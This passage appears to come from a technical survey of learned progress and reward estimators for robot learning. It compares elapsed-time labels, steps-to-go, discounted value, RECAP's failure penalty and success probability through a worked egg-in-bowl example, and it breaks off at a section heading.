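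Discounting can also make the reward favour routes that resemble the demonstrations. For example, a third route might take 20 steps and always succeed, but appear in no demonstration. If the estimator gives its intermediate states a score of 0, the robot receives no reward until the last step. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the demonstrated route, although the two are equally fast and safe. If the estimator instead scored the unfamiliar states highly, the new route would earn more. Without discounting, both routes earn 1.

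### Labels that can fall

Several developers keep time labels and add examples in which progress is lost. *ReWiND* (2025) plays part of a demonstration backwards. If the video runs in reverse for a few frames just after a robot has grasped a cup, the robot appears to drop it, and the labels fall to match.

In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to stalls. According to Nie and colleagues, Wang and colleagues leave some frames in order with rising labels, repeat others with constant labels, and reverse others with falling labels. Their estimator builds on a video model, which has learned how scenes develop over time, instead of a model trained mainly on still images. To test it on hesitations and retries as well as on expert videos, they also assembled a test set of 800 imperfect recordings whose frames human annotators labeled. The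 estimator outperformed earlier models on both the imperfect recordings and the expert videos, and Wang and colleagues report that it improved policies in simulation and on real robots.

Nie and colleagues point out that edited demonstrations are limited because they contain no failure states that were absent from the originals. For example, a reversed recording of the egg task would show the egg rising out of the bowl intact, but never a broken egg.

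*Motus2* (2026) uses recordings of real failures. In a successful recording, a segment of Δt steps that begins at step t gets Δt/(T − t), its share of the time remaining. In a failed recording, the same segment would get the negative of that number. A 10-step segment that begins at step 80 of 100 therefore scores 0.5 in a success and −0.5 in a failure. The failed recordings give the estimator labels for states that demonstrations lack. However, as with an end-only reward, a good first grasp is penalized if the robot drops the object later.

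Nie and colleagues train their model, Event2Reward, on time labels from clean successes and on comparisons between moments in imperfect attempts, so failed states need no numerical label. When a cup slips from a robot's gripper and falls back onto the table, it is hard to say how much progress remains, but it is clearly less than just before the drop. A language model and human annotators independently marked stalls, drops and recoveries in real robot recordings. If the robot drops an object and later recovers it, training penalises the model unless its score while the object is lost is lower, by a set margin, than its scores both before the drop and after the recovery.

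Nie and colleagues tested what the comparisons add by training policies on four tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for robot arms. The success rate, averaged over training, was 36.7% with both time labels and comparisons, and 19.6% with time labels alone. Adding preferences between whole recordings to time labels did not help (19.4%), probably because these preferences do not show when progress was lost.

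Training on comparisons alone also did worse than combining them with time labels. The model could satisfy the comparisons with tiny differences in score, and its scores varied by only about 0.002 within a recording, which makes a very weak reward. The combined model's scores varied by 0.51. Its time labels set the scale of the score, and the comparisons correct the score's direction.

The correction is incomplete. On held-out attempts in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, the combined model satisfied 54% of the comparisons, up from 42% with time labels alone.

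On real robots, policies trained with Event2Reward for 30 minutes on three precise insertion tasks also did well, succeeding 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% using Robometer and 23.3% using only a reward at the end. Each figure is an average over three training runs per task. Nie and colleagues use the score only for shaping, so the results show how quickly a robot learns but don't test whether the score would be safe as the only reward.

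### Shuffling the frames

A progress estimator can track elapsed time even without training on time labels. Ma and colleagues gave robot videos to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the percentages tended to rise steadily whatever the video showed. They suggest this may be because such models train on ordered videos and learn to use the order as a cue.

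Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), is meant to block this shortcut by shuffling the frames. It takes 30 frames from a video and presents the first as a fixed starting point. This is necessary because many tasks look just as plausible in reverse. For example, a reversed video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing. The model then receives the frames in random order and gives each a percentage, and it can see its earlier answers as it does so. The program then puts the percentages back in time order. *ROVER* (2025) reproduces the prompt, which also includes a warning that the robot's skill is unknown and an instruction to give a negative percentage if the scene is worse than at the start.

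To test GVL, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames. It is 1 when the scores rise throughout and −1 when they fall throughout. Without shuffling, the scores rose in both successful and failed attempts, so their VOCs were similar. With shuffling, successes tended to have higher VOCs than failures. Treating any attempt with a VOC below 0.5 as a failure was correct 71% of the time on six simulated tasks.

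Shuffling makes the problem harder, and results varied widely. The average VOC was 0.74 on RT-1, a large collection of demonstrations by one-armed robots, but the median was only 0.12 on 250 harder tasks for two-armed robots. That median rose to 0.37 when the model first received one solved example of the same task.

Ma and colleagues also used the scores to train policies on seven real tasks, giving more weight to demonstrated actions followed by a larger rise in score. In ten trials per task, success improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. The two that got worse had the lowest VOC, 0.09 and 0.19, and the overhead camera did not show their progress clearly.

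VOC still treats time order as the correct answer, which makes sense only for demonstrations without setbacks. Shuffling hides a frame's place in the sequence, but the image can still reveal it. If the arm always moves from left to right during a task, its position is enough to order the frames, even if the gripper is empty. Zhong and Lee warn that their own time-trained model may use such an "arm clock" instead of changes in the objects that matter to the task.

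## Progress as the time left to reach the goal

Steps-to-go avoids one fault of elapsed fraction because it doesn't depend on the time already spent. In the shirt example from the previous section, elapsed fraction gave the flat shirt different labels in the two recordings, although both demonstrators then took 40 steps to fold it. The steps-to-go label is 40 in both recordings.

Defining progress as the time left to reach the goal creates a different problem when an attempt can fail. How serious the problem is depends on which of three quantities researchers mean by "temporal distance".

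### Three quantities with one name

The shortest possible time is the number of steps on the shortest route to the goal. *Transitive RL* (2025), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, defines temporal distance this way and assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) learned such distances with reinforcement learning. Their agent received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached the goal, so the value of a state under the best policy was the negative of its distance to the goal.

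The expected time under a policy includes that policy's detours. *TVWorld* (2026), which studies agents that operate a television by remote control, compares the shortest path with the average number of presses that a random policy needs. Suppose a menu has four buttons, one of which opens the goal screen. Each of the other three opens a screen whose only button leads back to the menu. The shortest path is one press, but random pressing takes seven on average.

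An expected time computed only from successful attempts leaves out every attempt that never reaches the goal. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021), for example, defines distance as the expected number of steps from one state to another, given that the policy visited both in the same episode.

In the egg task, the three quantities have these values at the start of each route:

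| Quantity | Careful route | Quick route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible time | 20 | 5 |
| Expected time, all attempts | 20 | infinite |
| Expected time, successful attempts only | 20 | 5 |

The expected time of the quick route is infinite because 30% of attempts break the only egg and never reach the goal. The other two quantities do not account for those attempts.

Labels taken from timestamps give the average time left among successful attempts, since a failed recording never reaches the goal. This average equals the demonstrators' expected time to the goal when every recorded attempt succeeds, but the two differ once the data include a policy that sometimes fails.

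### Why the time left is a value function

Let μ be the demonstrators' policy, and let d(s) be the expected number of steps they need from state s. Suppose each step before the goal costs 1, so the reward is −1, and nothing is discounted. An attempt that is in state s at step t and reaches the goal at step T has a return of −(T − t) from then on. Averaging over the demonstrators' attempts gives

V^μ(s) = E[−(T − t)] = −d(s).

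The expected time also satisfies d(s) = 1 + E[d(s′)], where s′ is the next state when the demonstrators act. The time left therefore falls by 1 per step on average while they act. A robot action that lowers d by 3 saves two steps compared with the demonstrators' usual behaviour, and one that raises d by 4 loses five.

A reward equal to the fall in d thus measures how much better or worse each action is than the demonstrators' average. But like any plain difference, it does not favour speed unless later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at d = 20 and moves at a steady pace gets a return of 13.0 if it finishes in 10 steps, 8.8 if it takes 20, and 4.9 if it takes 40.

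### Robots that practise on their own predictions

Ghasemipour and colleagues built a full training method on this reward. They began with PaLI, a general-purpose image and text model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on demonstrations to predict both the demonstrator's next action and the number of steps left. The model predicts the steps left as a probability distribution, and d is the mean of that distribution. The robot then practises, and its reward at each step is the decrease in d. A frozen copy of the model calculates the rewards, so they do not shift as the policy changes.

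An episode ends as a success once d, the predicted time left, falls to a small threshold. This proved more reliable than training the model to classify success directly. However, a scene that wrongly looks finished earns almost the full reward and also ends the attempt as a success. Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small reward bonus for true completion in their simulated peg-and-socket task, because the cameras could not show whether the peg was all the way in.

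They expect the leftover term to help a policy beat the demonstrators' speed and stay where the demonstrators were competent. They tested the first benefit in a simple simulation where a point has to travel to a random target. The demonstrations were deliberately bad, visiting five other places before heading for the target. A policy trained by imitation copied the detours, but after practice it moved almost optimally, without ever receiving a true reward. This makes sense because positions near the target have fewer steps left on average, even in data full of detours. The point could not break or lose anything, so the test gives little evidence about whether the reward also keeps a policy where the demonstrators were competent.

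The larger experiments used LanguageTable, in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a board according to written instructions. In simulation, a policy trained on a tenth of the available demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. Adding 10% more robot time for practice raised this to 75%, whereas eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. On real robots, about 20 hours of practice raised success from roughly 62% to 87%, and one person could watch several robots at once. The robots also practised pushing a plastic banana, which neither the policy nor the reward model had seen in the robot data. Success rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours, as the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or tips so that it would not spin.

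These results show that practice with a steps-to-go reward can work much better than collecting more demonstrations, but not how much of the gain comes from this definition of progress, because Ghasemipour and colleagues did not train with a different one for comparison. The tasks also suit the definition, because nearly every mistake only added to the time needed to finish. A robot that pushes a block the wrong way can push it back, and an operator reset the board if a block fell off.

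Ghasemipour and colleagues note two limits of their approach. Demonstrations may lack both the states that follow a failure and examples of recovering from them, so predictions in those states are unreliable. Training past the point of best performance can also lower the success rate, which they describe as over-optimising the reward.

Their use of the mean also discards information about risk. In one recording of the peg task, the policy lets go of the peg too early. The predicted distribution of steps remaining then changes from a single peak at a few steps to several peaks, ranging from a quick recovery to a long one. A reward based on the worst part of that distribution would penalise the early release more heavily. Ghasemipour and colleagues mention such risk-aware versions but leave them to future work.

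### Distances between frames and times in seconds

Other systems share the vocabulary of time but learn different targets. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a model on pairs of frames from successful videos. For frames u and v of a T-frame video, the label is

(v − u)/(T − 1),

which is negative if the second frame comes earlier. The reward for a step is the predicted distance from the frame before it to the frame after it, plus a bonus for success.

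Dividing by T − 1 makes this label the difference between two elapsed fractions, so it depends on the recording's length, unlike steps-to-go. Because the model predicts each pair separately, its predicted changes may not sum to zero when an agent returns to where it started, as changes in a single score would. Small errors could therefore let an agent earn reward by going in circles. The reversed pairs teach the model that undoing a step loses progress, which reduces this risk but does not rule it out.

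Liu and colleagues justify the target by assuming that actions have predictable results and that the expert takes the fastest route. Under those assumptions, the time left in a video is the shortest possible time to the goal. They also need each image to identify one stage of the task. In their example, a hand passes the same point twice, four steps before the end as it reaches to open a drawer and one step before the end as it withdraws. A model that sees only one frame at a time learns the average, 2.5 steps. Giving it several recent frames would let it tell the two visits apart.

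Their experiments met the assumptions fairly well. For each of ten simulated tasks with a robot arm, they used 100 videos of a scripted controller, which does not hesitate as a person might. Within 200,000 steps, the policies succeeded almost every time on nine of the tasks and outperformed policies trained on the simulator's hand-written dense reward. The policies' own reward included a true success signal, so they did not have to rely on the learned distance to recognise the goal.

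In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the original unit and predict the seconds left until completion. Each frame's label is the completion time minus the frame's time, or zero once the task is done. For some data sources, they trim the end of the recording because the robot may keep moving after it has finished the task. The labels need no human judgment of progress, so the researchers could train on more than 7,000 hours of robot and human video. Half the labels are below 12 seconds, and the largest is 636 seconds.

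They prefer seconds to fractions because a score of 0.5 can mean five seconds left in one task and five minutes in another. Liang and colleagues also classify time left separately from completion percentages.

Time to completion is undefined when the robot never completes the task. For 10% of the training samples, Huang and colleagues swap in an instruction from another recording. The clip then doesn't show the robot completing the stated task, so they drop the time-to-completion label and train the model to report the mismatch in words. A failed attempt, such as one in which the robot breaks an egg it was supposed to put in a bowl, has no time to completion either.

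### What goes wrong when attempts can fail

*Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023), a thesis based on joint work with Eysenbach, Schneider and Salakhutdinov, analyses this gap. In its simplest example, an agent can take either a risky action that reaches the goal in one step with probability p and otherwise traps it forever, or a safe route that always takes two steps. A model trained on the time between recorded states learns a distance of 1 for the risky action and 2 for the safe route, whatever p is, because trapped attempts never reach the goal and so provide no label.

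The resulting loss can be very large. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step away from the goal, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1. The expected discounted penalty is 1.99 on the safe route and 90.1 on the risky one, yet an agent that follows the learned distance takes the risky one. As γ approaches 1, the difference between the two penalties grows without limit.

The egg task has the same structure. Suppose a developer records 100 careful and 100 quick attempts and keeps the 170 that reach the goal. At the start, the average time left is 13.8 steps. The first step of the quick route lowers it to 4, for a reward of 9.8. The first step of the careful route raises it to 19, for a reward of −5.2. A robot that takes the quick route therefore earns most of its reward on the first step, before it has handled the egg.

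The quick route may also have the higher full return, depending on how many steps to go the estimator predicts for a broken egg, a case for which it has no label. With γ = 0.9, the quick route has the higher return unless that prediction exceeds 52, and no label in the estimator's data exceeds 20. Without discounting, the careful route's return is higher by 0.3 times the prediction. If a broken egg in the bowl looks nearly finished and the estimator predicts 2 steps to go, the difference is only 0.6 out of a total of 13.8.

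One response is to replace the infinite distance with a large finite one. Eysenbach and colleagues had their network predict probabilities for a fixed list of distances, the last of which covered everything at or beyond N steps. If each failure counts as N steps, the quick route has an expected time of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × N. This is below the careful route's 20 steps whenever N is below 55, so the robot risks breaking eggs if the developer sets N to 50 but takes the careful route if N is 60. A step limit has the same effect if failed attempts are penalized 1 per step until the limit.

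The expected time can be finite even when success depends on chance. If each try takes 10 steps and the robot can always try again, a success probability of p per try gives an expected time of 10/p. But when p is low, a small change in it can change the expected time a lot. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.94, the expected time rises by about 0.1 steps, but if it falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the time rises from 200 to 250 steps. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) likewise warns that when goals are hard to reach, small single-step errors can become large errors in the predicted time.

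Averaging over successes also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct trip is never longer than a trip through some stopping point. In Akella's example, an agent has no control over where it goes. From the start it moves to state A with probability p, and from A it reaches the goal with probability p or becomes trapped. If it doesn't move to A, it takes a three-step path that always reaches the goal. The distances from the start to A and from A to the goal are both 1. With p = 0.5, however, the distance from the start to the goal is 2.67, because many of the successful attempts took the three-step path. A planner that adds the two shorter distances would expect to arrive in 2 steps, though the route through A reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.25.

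Akella also compared learned distances with a probability-based method on three simulated robot tasks. Policies trained on regressed distances learned to move a gripper to a target, but did little better than untrained policies on two block-pushing tasks, where a bad push can knock the block off the table. The probability-based method solved all three tasks. The risk of a bad push probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because a second distance method, which predicted a distribution over step counts, failed even at moving the gripper.

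### Distances that include the risk

Akella fixes this by predicting, for each number of steps t, the probability of being at the goal t steps from now. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a goal the agent may never reach has a low probability at every t. In the egg task, the careful route has a probability of 1 at step 20, and the quick route has a probability of 0.7 from step 5 onward. The method chooses an action by weighting the probabilities by γ^t and summing them, so the discount factor γ combines time and risk.

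Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, turn such probabilities back into a distance. Let p(g | s) be the discounted probability of finding the agent at goal g at a random later time, if it starts in s. Their successor distance is

d(s, g) = min over policies of log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)].

The numerator corrects for the chance that an agent already at the goal leaves it. This distance obeys the triangle inequality even when actions have random results. If the agent can stay at the goal and always takes the same time to get there, the distance is proportional to that time.

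Dividing the distance by log(1/γ) converts it to steps, so risk can be expressed as extra steps. In the egg task with γ = 0.99, the 30% risk adds 35.5 steps, which gives the quick route a length of about 40.5, compared with 20 for the careful route. With γ = 0.9, the same risk adds only 3.4 steps, so the quick route is shorter, with a length of 8.4.

The triangle inequality is useful because it lets a model combine parts of different recordings. If one demonstrator went from A to B and another from B to C, the distance from A to C can be no more than the sum of those two distances, even if nobody made the whole trip. Distances learned directly from recordings usually describe the policy that produced the recordings. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints that turn these into the distances of the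 best policy, even when actions have random results and the demonstrations are poor. The proof requires data that cover every state and action, which no collection of robot recordings does.

### When speed is what the user wants

A reward based on the time left is reasonable when the user wants the task done as fast as possible, failures only cause delay, and nothing else about the execution matters. Many warehouse jobs nearly meet these conditions. People operating a robot by remote control are often slower than the robot could be, so a reward for beating their time can be what the developer needs.

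Akella found that ignoring speed was a mistake when a simulated car had to drive to a given point. The probability-based method reached the point in 85% of attempts and took 37.5 steps on average. A standard method with a dense reward for getting closer to the goal succeeded every time and averaged 20.1 steps, close to the 18.5 of a planner that knew the car's exact dynamics. Discounting gave the probability-based method some reward for arriving sooner, but in practice too little to make it fast.

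Huang and colleagues make the preference for speed explicit. When they train real robots, each step gives a reward of −1 until a person confirms success, and minus the predicted time left serves as a potential for shaping. On four tasks, such as moving a steak from a pan to a plate, policies trained on a fixed set of recordings succeeded in 82.5% of trials, compared with 22.5% when the step penalty was used alone. Because both rewards penalize time, this comparison shows that the predictions help a robot learn but doesn't test whether it should hurry. As written, the reward also has no separate penalty for failure, so an attempt that an operator stops early as a failure is penalized for fewer steps than a slow success. Only the shaping term counteracts this, by subtracting up to 0.1 for each second that the model predicts is left at the end.

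The usual measure of speed, like the labels, leaves out failed trials. Huang and colleagues report the average length of successful trials only. When the robot learned by practising the steak task, the policy trained with RynnValue succeeded in 75% of trials and needed 18.6 batches of actions on average, while the one trained with Robometer succeeded in 45% and needed 15.2. The Robometer policy's lower average does not establish that it is faster, because it excludes the 55% of trials in which that policy failed, and these may well have been the harder ones.

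Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their targets assume "an approximately minimum-time objective" and suggest adding terms for energy, safety or precision. Such terms can matter even when every failure is recoverable. If the robot in the egg task had a full carton and could start again at once after each breakage, the quick route would take 7.1 steps on average, clearly faster than the careful one. But the robot would break three eggs for every seven it placed in a bowl, and a reward based only on time would not penalize the loss of those eggs.

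A reward model cannot learn the missing penalties from the demonstrations, because timestamps show how long a step took but not why. If a demonstrator pauses before lowering a full cup, the pause adds to the time left in every earlier frame. A robot that skips the pause earns more under a discounted reward, whether the demonstrator was struggling with the controls or trying not to spill.

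## Progress as discounted value

In the egg task, the expected time of the quick route is infinite because some attempts never reach the goal. Discounting gives those attempts a finite score. An attempt that reaches the goal after T more steps counts as γ^T, and one that never gets there counts as zero. The discounted value of a state is the average over the ways the attempt could continue:

V(s) = E[γ^T], with γ^∞ = 0.

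With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps from certain success has a value of 0.90. A state with a broken egg has a value of 0, so failed recordings provide labels too.

*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, interprets γ as the chance that an attempt continues at each step rather than being cut off. Then γ^T is the chance of lasting T steps, and V(s) is the chance of reaching the goal before a cut-off. With γ = 0.99, the careful route would lose 18% of its attempts to cut-offs and the quick route about 5%. If the robot really faces such a risk, say from people who interrupt it, γ can describe that risk. Otherwise, the robot hurries to avoid interruptions that won't happen. With γ = 1 there is no cut-off, and the value is the probability of success.

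### Where it agrees with steps-to-go

In a deterministic environment, the best policy takes the shortest route to the goal. A state d steps from the goal then has a value of γ^d, which falls as d rises, so discounted value and the shortest possible time to the goal rank states in the same order.

A step towards the goal always lowers steps-to-go by 1, but from d steps away it raises discounted value by γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ), which is tiny when the goal is far away. With γ = 0.99, the last step to the goal raises the value by 0.01, while the step from 500 to 499 steps away raises it by about 0.00007. A learned model's errors could easily hide a change that small.

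When results are random, discounted value and expected steps-to-go can even rank options differently. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, a teleporter sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, so that it arrives after either 2 or 11 steps, or 6.5 on average. With γ = 0.99, the teleporter's value is 0.938, the same as for a certain arrival in 6.4 steps. This is slightly below the 6.5-step average because each further step of delay reduces the value by less than the one before, and the gap grows with stronger discounting. With γ = 0.9, the teleporter has a value of 0.562, higher than the 0.531 for a certain arrival in 6 steps, whereas expected steps-to-go would favour the certain arrival.

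### The exchange rate between speed and reliability

A single number, γ, decides how much reliability an agent should give up to save time. For the two routes in the egg task, the values at the start are:

| γ | Careful route (20 steps, always succeeds) | Quick route (5 steps, succeeds 70% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.666 |
| 0.98 | 0.668 | 0.633 |
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.542 |

The preference switches where γ^15 = 0.7, at a γ of about 0.977. (The returns given earlier for a reward at the end are slightly higher, because a reward on the 20th step undergoes only 19 discounts. This does not affect which route is better.)

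Discounted value trades success rate against speed proportionally. With γ = 0.99, finishing 69 steps sooner offsets a halving of the success rate, whether from 100% to 50% or from 10% to 5%. A person who has to clean up after the failures would hardly see those two drops as equal, since the first adds 50 failures per 100 attempts and the second adds 5.

The trade-off that the discount factor γ sets between speed and success depends on how often the robot acts. With γ = 0.99, a robot would give up half its successes to finish 69 steps sooner. Those steps take 1.4 seconds at 50 actions per second, but 69 seconds at one action per second. To keep the slower robot's trade-off at the faster rate, the developer would have to raise γ to about 0.9998.

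Developers rarely choose γ with this trade-off in mind. A lower γ makes training more stable by reducing the influence of distant, hard-to-predict outcomes, so they tend to tune it like any other training setting and introduce a preference for speed without intending to.

How much this preference affects the agent depends on how the developer converts scores to reward. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the estimator gives exact values for each route. The score is 0.57 one step into the quick route and 0.38 one step into the careful route, so an agent that looks only one step ahead takes the quick route. But if the developer rewards the plain difference in scores without discounting, total reward depends only on the final score. The careful route always ends at 1, so it earns more whatever γ the estimator uses.

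### Whose value it is

A state's discounted value depends on the policy that continues the task. The table gives the value of one starting state in the egg task under three policies.

| Policy that continues | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators, who always take the careful route | 0.818 | 0.358 |
| Current agent, which takes each route half the time | 0.742 | 0.450 |
| Best possible policy | 0.818 | 0.542 |

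The demonstrators' value stays fixed while the agent trains, which makes it convenient. But it reflects the demonstrators' skill, not the robot's.

The current agent's value changes as the agent learns, so developers have to keep updating the estimator. Liang and colleagues note another problem, which is that the expected return can stay high after the robot loses something it had achieved if it is likely to recover. If a robot drops a cup and nearly always picks it up again within ten steps, the drop lowers the value by only about a tenth at γ = 0.99. That is correct as a forecast, but a user who wants to know how much of the task is complete would expect a larger decrease.

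Value under the best possible policy is the most useful target but the hardest to learn, because the recordings may not include that policy. Averaging the outcomes in a set of recordings estimates value under the policy that produced them. To get closer to the best policy's value, *Transitive RL* and related methods use an asymmetric loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which shifts the estimate towards the better outcomes in the data.

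Weighting underestimates more heavily than overestimates helps when the better outcomes came from better actions, but it overstates the value when they came from luck. Suppose a developer fits a value directly to the recorded outcomes of the quick route and weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. With γ = 0.99, the fitted value is 0.908 instead of the true 0.666, which puts the quick route above the careful one. Some methods avoid this by using an ordinary average over what happens after an action and favouring better outcomes only when comparing actions.

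*Transitive RL* also estimates the value of a long trip by multiplying the values of two shorter ones. This takes far fewer rounds of updating than working back one step at a time. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that when results are random, the idealised form of this rule converges to the value of the luckiest possible route, and more data does not fix this. In the egg task, the rule would score the quick route at 0.951, as if no egg ever broke. Chowdhury and colleagues add a one-step target that averages over the possible next states, and their method had the highest average success rate on 19 simulated tasks.

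### Goal proximity and VIP

Two earlier systems turned discounted time into a learned progress score. In 2021, Lee, Szot and colleagues labeled each frame of a demonstration δ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of steps left and δ = 0.95 (*Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*). They called the score "goal proximity" and rewarded the agent for increases in it. The label is 0.60 halfway through a 20-step demonstration and 0.36 halfway through a 40-step one. They write that slow and fast demonstrations result in the same progress, but this is true only if progress is measured as the fraction of the demonstration completed.

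The demonstrations contained no examples of the agent's mistakes, so Lee and colleagues also trained the estimator on the agent's own attempts. Without a task reward, they could not tell which attempts had succeeded, so they labelled every state in them 0. If the agent and the demonstrators visit a state equally often, the best prediction for that state is half the demonstrators' label. When the agent succeeds, training on its attempts therefore lowers the scores of the states that led to success, although they expect early stopping and a falling learning rate to limit this effect.

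*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) notes that the zero labels also penalise states that could lead to the goal by a shorter path than the demonstrators took. In theory, discounted time rewards shortcuts, but with these labels it can instead reward resemblance to the demonstrators.

The method still worked well in simulation. In a grid of four rooms, the agent reached nearly every goal within two million steps, even when the demonstrations covered only 25% of the starting points and goals. A policy that copied the demonstrators' actions reached about 60%. Discounted labels did better than linear ones on most tasks.

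Rewarding increases in proximity worked poorly on one task, turning a block in a robot hand. The agent did much better when the researchers kept the proximity function but used log f − log(1 − f) as the reward, where f is the function's output. This reward is negative when f is below 0.5. Success was the only way to end an episode early, so the negative rewards pushed the agent to finish, much like a penalty for each step.

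Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, extended the idea to ordinary video of people. Their model, VIP, learned from about 72,000 short clips of everyday activities, filmed from the point of view of the person doing them. It treats each stretch of video as an attempt to reach its own last frame. Every frame before that one costs 1, with γ = 0.98, so a frame T steps from the end has a value of

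−(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

This is γ^T on a different scale, and it ranks policies the same way. Never reaching the goal would incur a total penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 50. But every stretch of video reaches its own last frame, which VIP treats as the goal, so its training data never included that penalty.

VIP converts each image to a vector and uses the distance between the vectors for the current image and a goal image to measure how much of the task remains. This distance is the same in both directions, even for a change like breaking an egg, which is quick but can't be undone. If VIP places a broken egg close to a whole one, it also scores the broken egg as nearly whole when the goal is a whole egg.

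The distances were nevertheless useful on tasks where most mistakes can be undone. In a simulated kitchen, a planner that tried several action sequences and kept those with the best VIP scores succeeded about 30% of the time, rising to 44% when it could try more sequences. With other image models as the reward, trying more sequences often made results worse, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the planner exploiting faults in the scores.

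On a real robot with 20 demonstrations per task, giving more weight to actions with a high VIP reward raised success from 2 to 9 trials in 10 at folding a towel, and from 1 to 6 in 10 at placing a toy melon on a plate. All the demonstrations were successful, so the gain came from picking out their more important moments rather than from recognising failures.

The choice of discount factor can also introduce a preference that is easy to miss. Lee and colleagues used 0.95, and Ma and colleagues used 0.98, which appears alongside the learning rate in VIP's list of training settings. In the egg task, an agent that chose by exact value would take the quick route at 0.95 and the careful route at 0.98.

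### RECAP

RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence, sets the price of time and the price of failure separately. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used it to train a robot model of the same name to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. It has no discount factor. A person judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the rewards are:

- −1 for every step before the last
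- 0 on the last step of a success
- −C on the last step of a failure, where C is a large constant

The value of a state is minus the expected number of steps until the attempt ends, minus a failure penalty C times the probability of failure. If C is large enough, an early failure cannot have a higher value than a slow success.

In the egg task, the careful route takes 20 steps and the quick route takes 5 steps plus an expected failure penalty of 0.3C, so the careful route is better if C is above 50. Each percentage point of success is worth C/100 steps at any success rate, whereas with discounting its worth depends on the success rate. Amin and colleagues say only that C is large enough to give failed attempts low values.

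They then rescale the values for each task by its maximum episode length, so that predictions lie between −1 and 0. This could limit the penalty for failure. If failures sit at the bottom of the range, a failure is penalised no more than a success that takes the maximum length, L. The expected penalty for the quick route is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3L, and the careful route is better only if L is above 55. With a maximum of 40 steps, the estimator would favour the quick route despite the risk of breaking eggs, however large C was before rescaling.

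The right penalty C depends on what the user wants. Suppose a robot repeats a task all day, restarts immediately after each attempt and loses only time when it fails. Setting C to the average time per success under the best policy, including time lost to failures, then maximises successes per hour. With a full carton of eggs this is 7.1 steps, so the quick route is better. A much larger C leads to fewer failures but also fewer successes per hour, which makes sense if a failure spills coffee or ruins a box.

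RECAP scores actions by how the value changes, rather than training the robot directly to seek out high-scoring states. It compares the value at each moment with the value 50 steps later, which is one second at the robot's control rate, and subtracts the penalty for those 50 steps. The result, called the advantage, is positive if the robot got more than a second closer to finishing in that second, or made failure less likely. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Corrections by human operators are always labeled positive. When the robot is deployed, the label is always set to positive.

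The estimator learns from demonstrations and from the robot's own attempts, so it predicts an average value across the people and earlier versions of the policy that produced the data. Amin and colleagues retrain it after each round of practice. They chose this simple average over methods that try to estimate the best policy's value because they found the simpler approach highly reliable.

Their main measure is throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and on a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with training only on demonstrations for the task. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate test, the researchers counted a folded shirt as a success only if the collar faced up. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%, measured from a starting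 position in which the earlier policy often failed.

In these experiments, the robot had to finish a shirt or an espresso within 200 seconds and a box within 600, and most of the remaining failures in box assembly came from running out of time. An espresso attempt also failed if the robot spilled coffee or dropped the filter holder. The penalty for each step therefore reflected a preference for speed that the users already had, and the success label accounted for some of the damage that a reward based only on time would ignore.

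Another RECAP setting that affects speed is the share of actions that get the positive label. For most tasks it is about 40% of the robot's own data. For T-shirts and shorts, where policies trained on good demonstrations were reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues cut it to about 10%. The first round of practice raised success above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster, for a total throughput gain of 50%. RECAP had much higher throughput than two other ways of training a policy from the same data, but they did not compare it with other definitions of progress, so the results cannot show how much of the gain came from the choice of value.

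## Progress as the probability of eventual success

If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, the value of a state is the probability that the attempt succeeds. For a policy π and a state s, this is

V^π(s) = P(success, if π acts from s onwards).

A companion quantity fixes the next action, a:

Q^π(s, a) = P(success, if the agent takes a in s and π acts afterwards).

*TreeHCA* (2026), a training method for language-model agents that use tools over several turns, adopts both definitions. Its Q averages over everything a tool might return, so a search query gets the same score whether or not it returned a useful page. The method also holds the policy fixed while it collects a round of attempts, since the probabilities apply only to that policy.

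At the start of the egg task, the probability of eventual success is 1.0 for a policy that takes the careful route, 0.7 for one that takes the quick route, and 0.85 for one that takes each route half the time. The lengths of the routes, 20 and 5 steps respectively, do not affect these probabilities. Once the egg is broken, the probability is 0 under every policy.

### Will succeed or has succeeded

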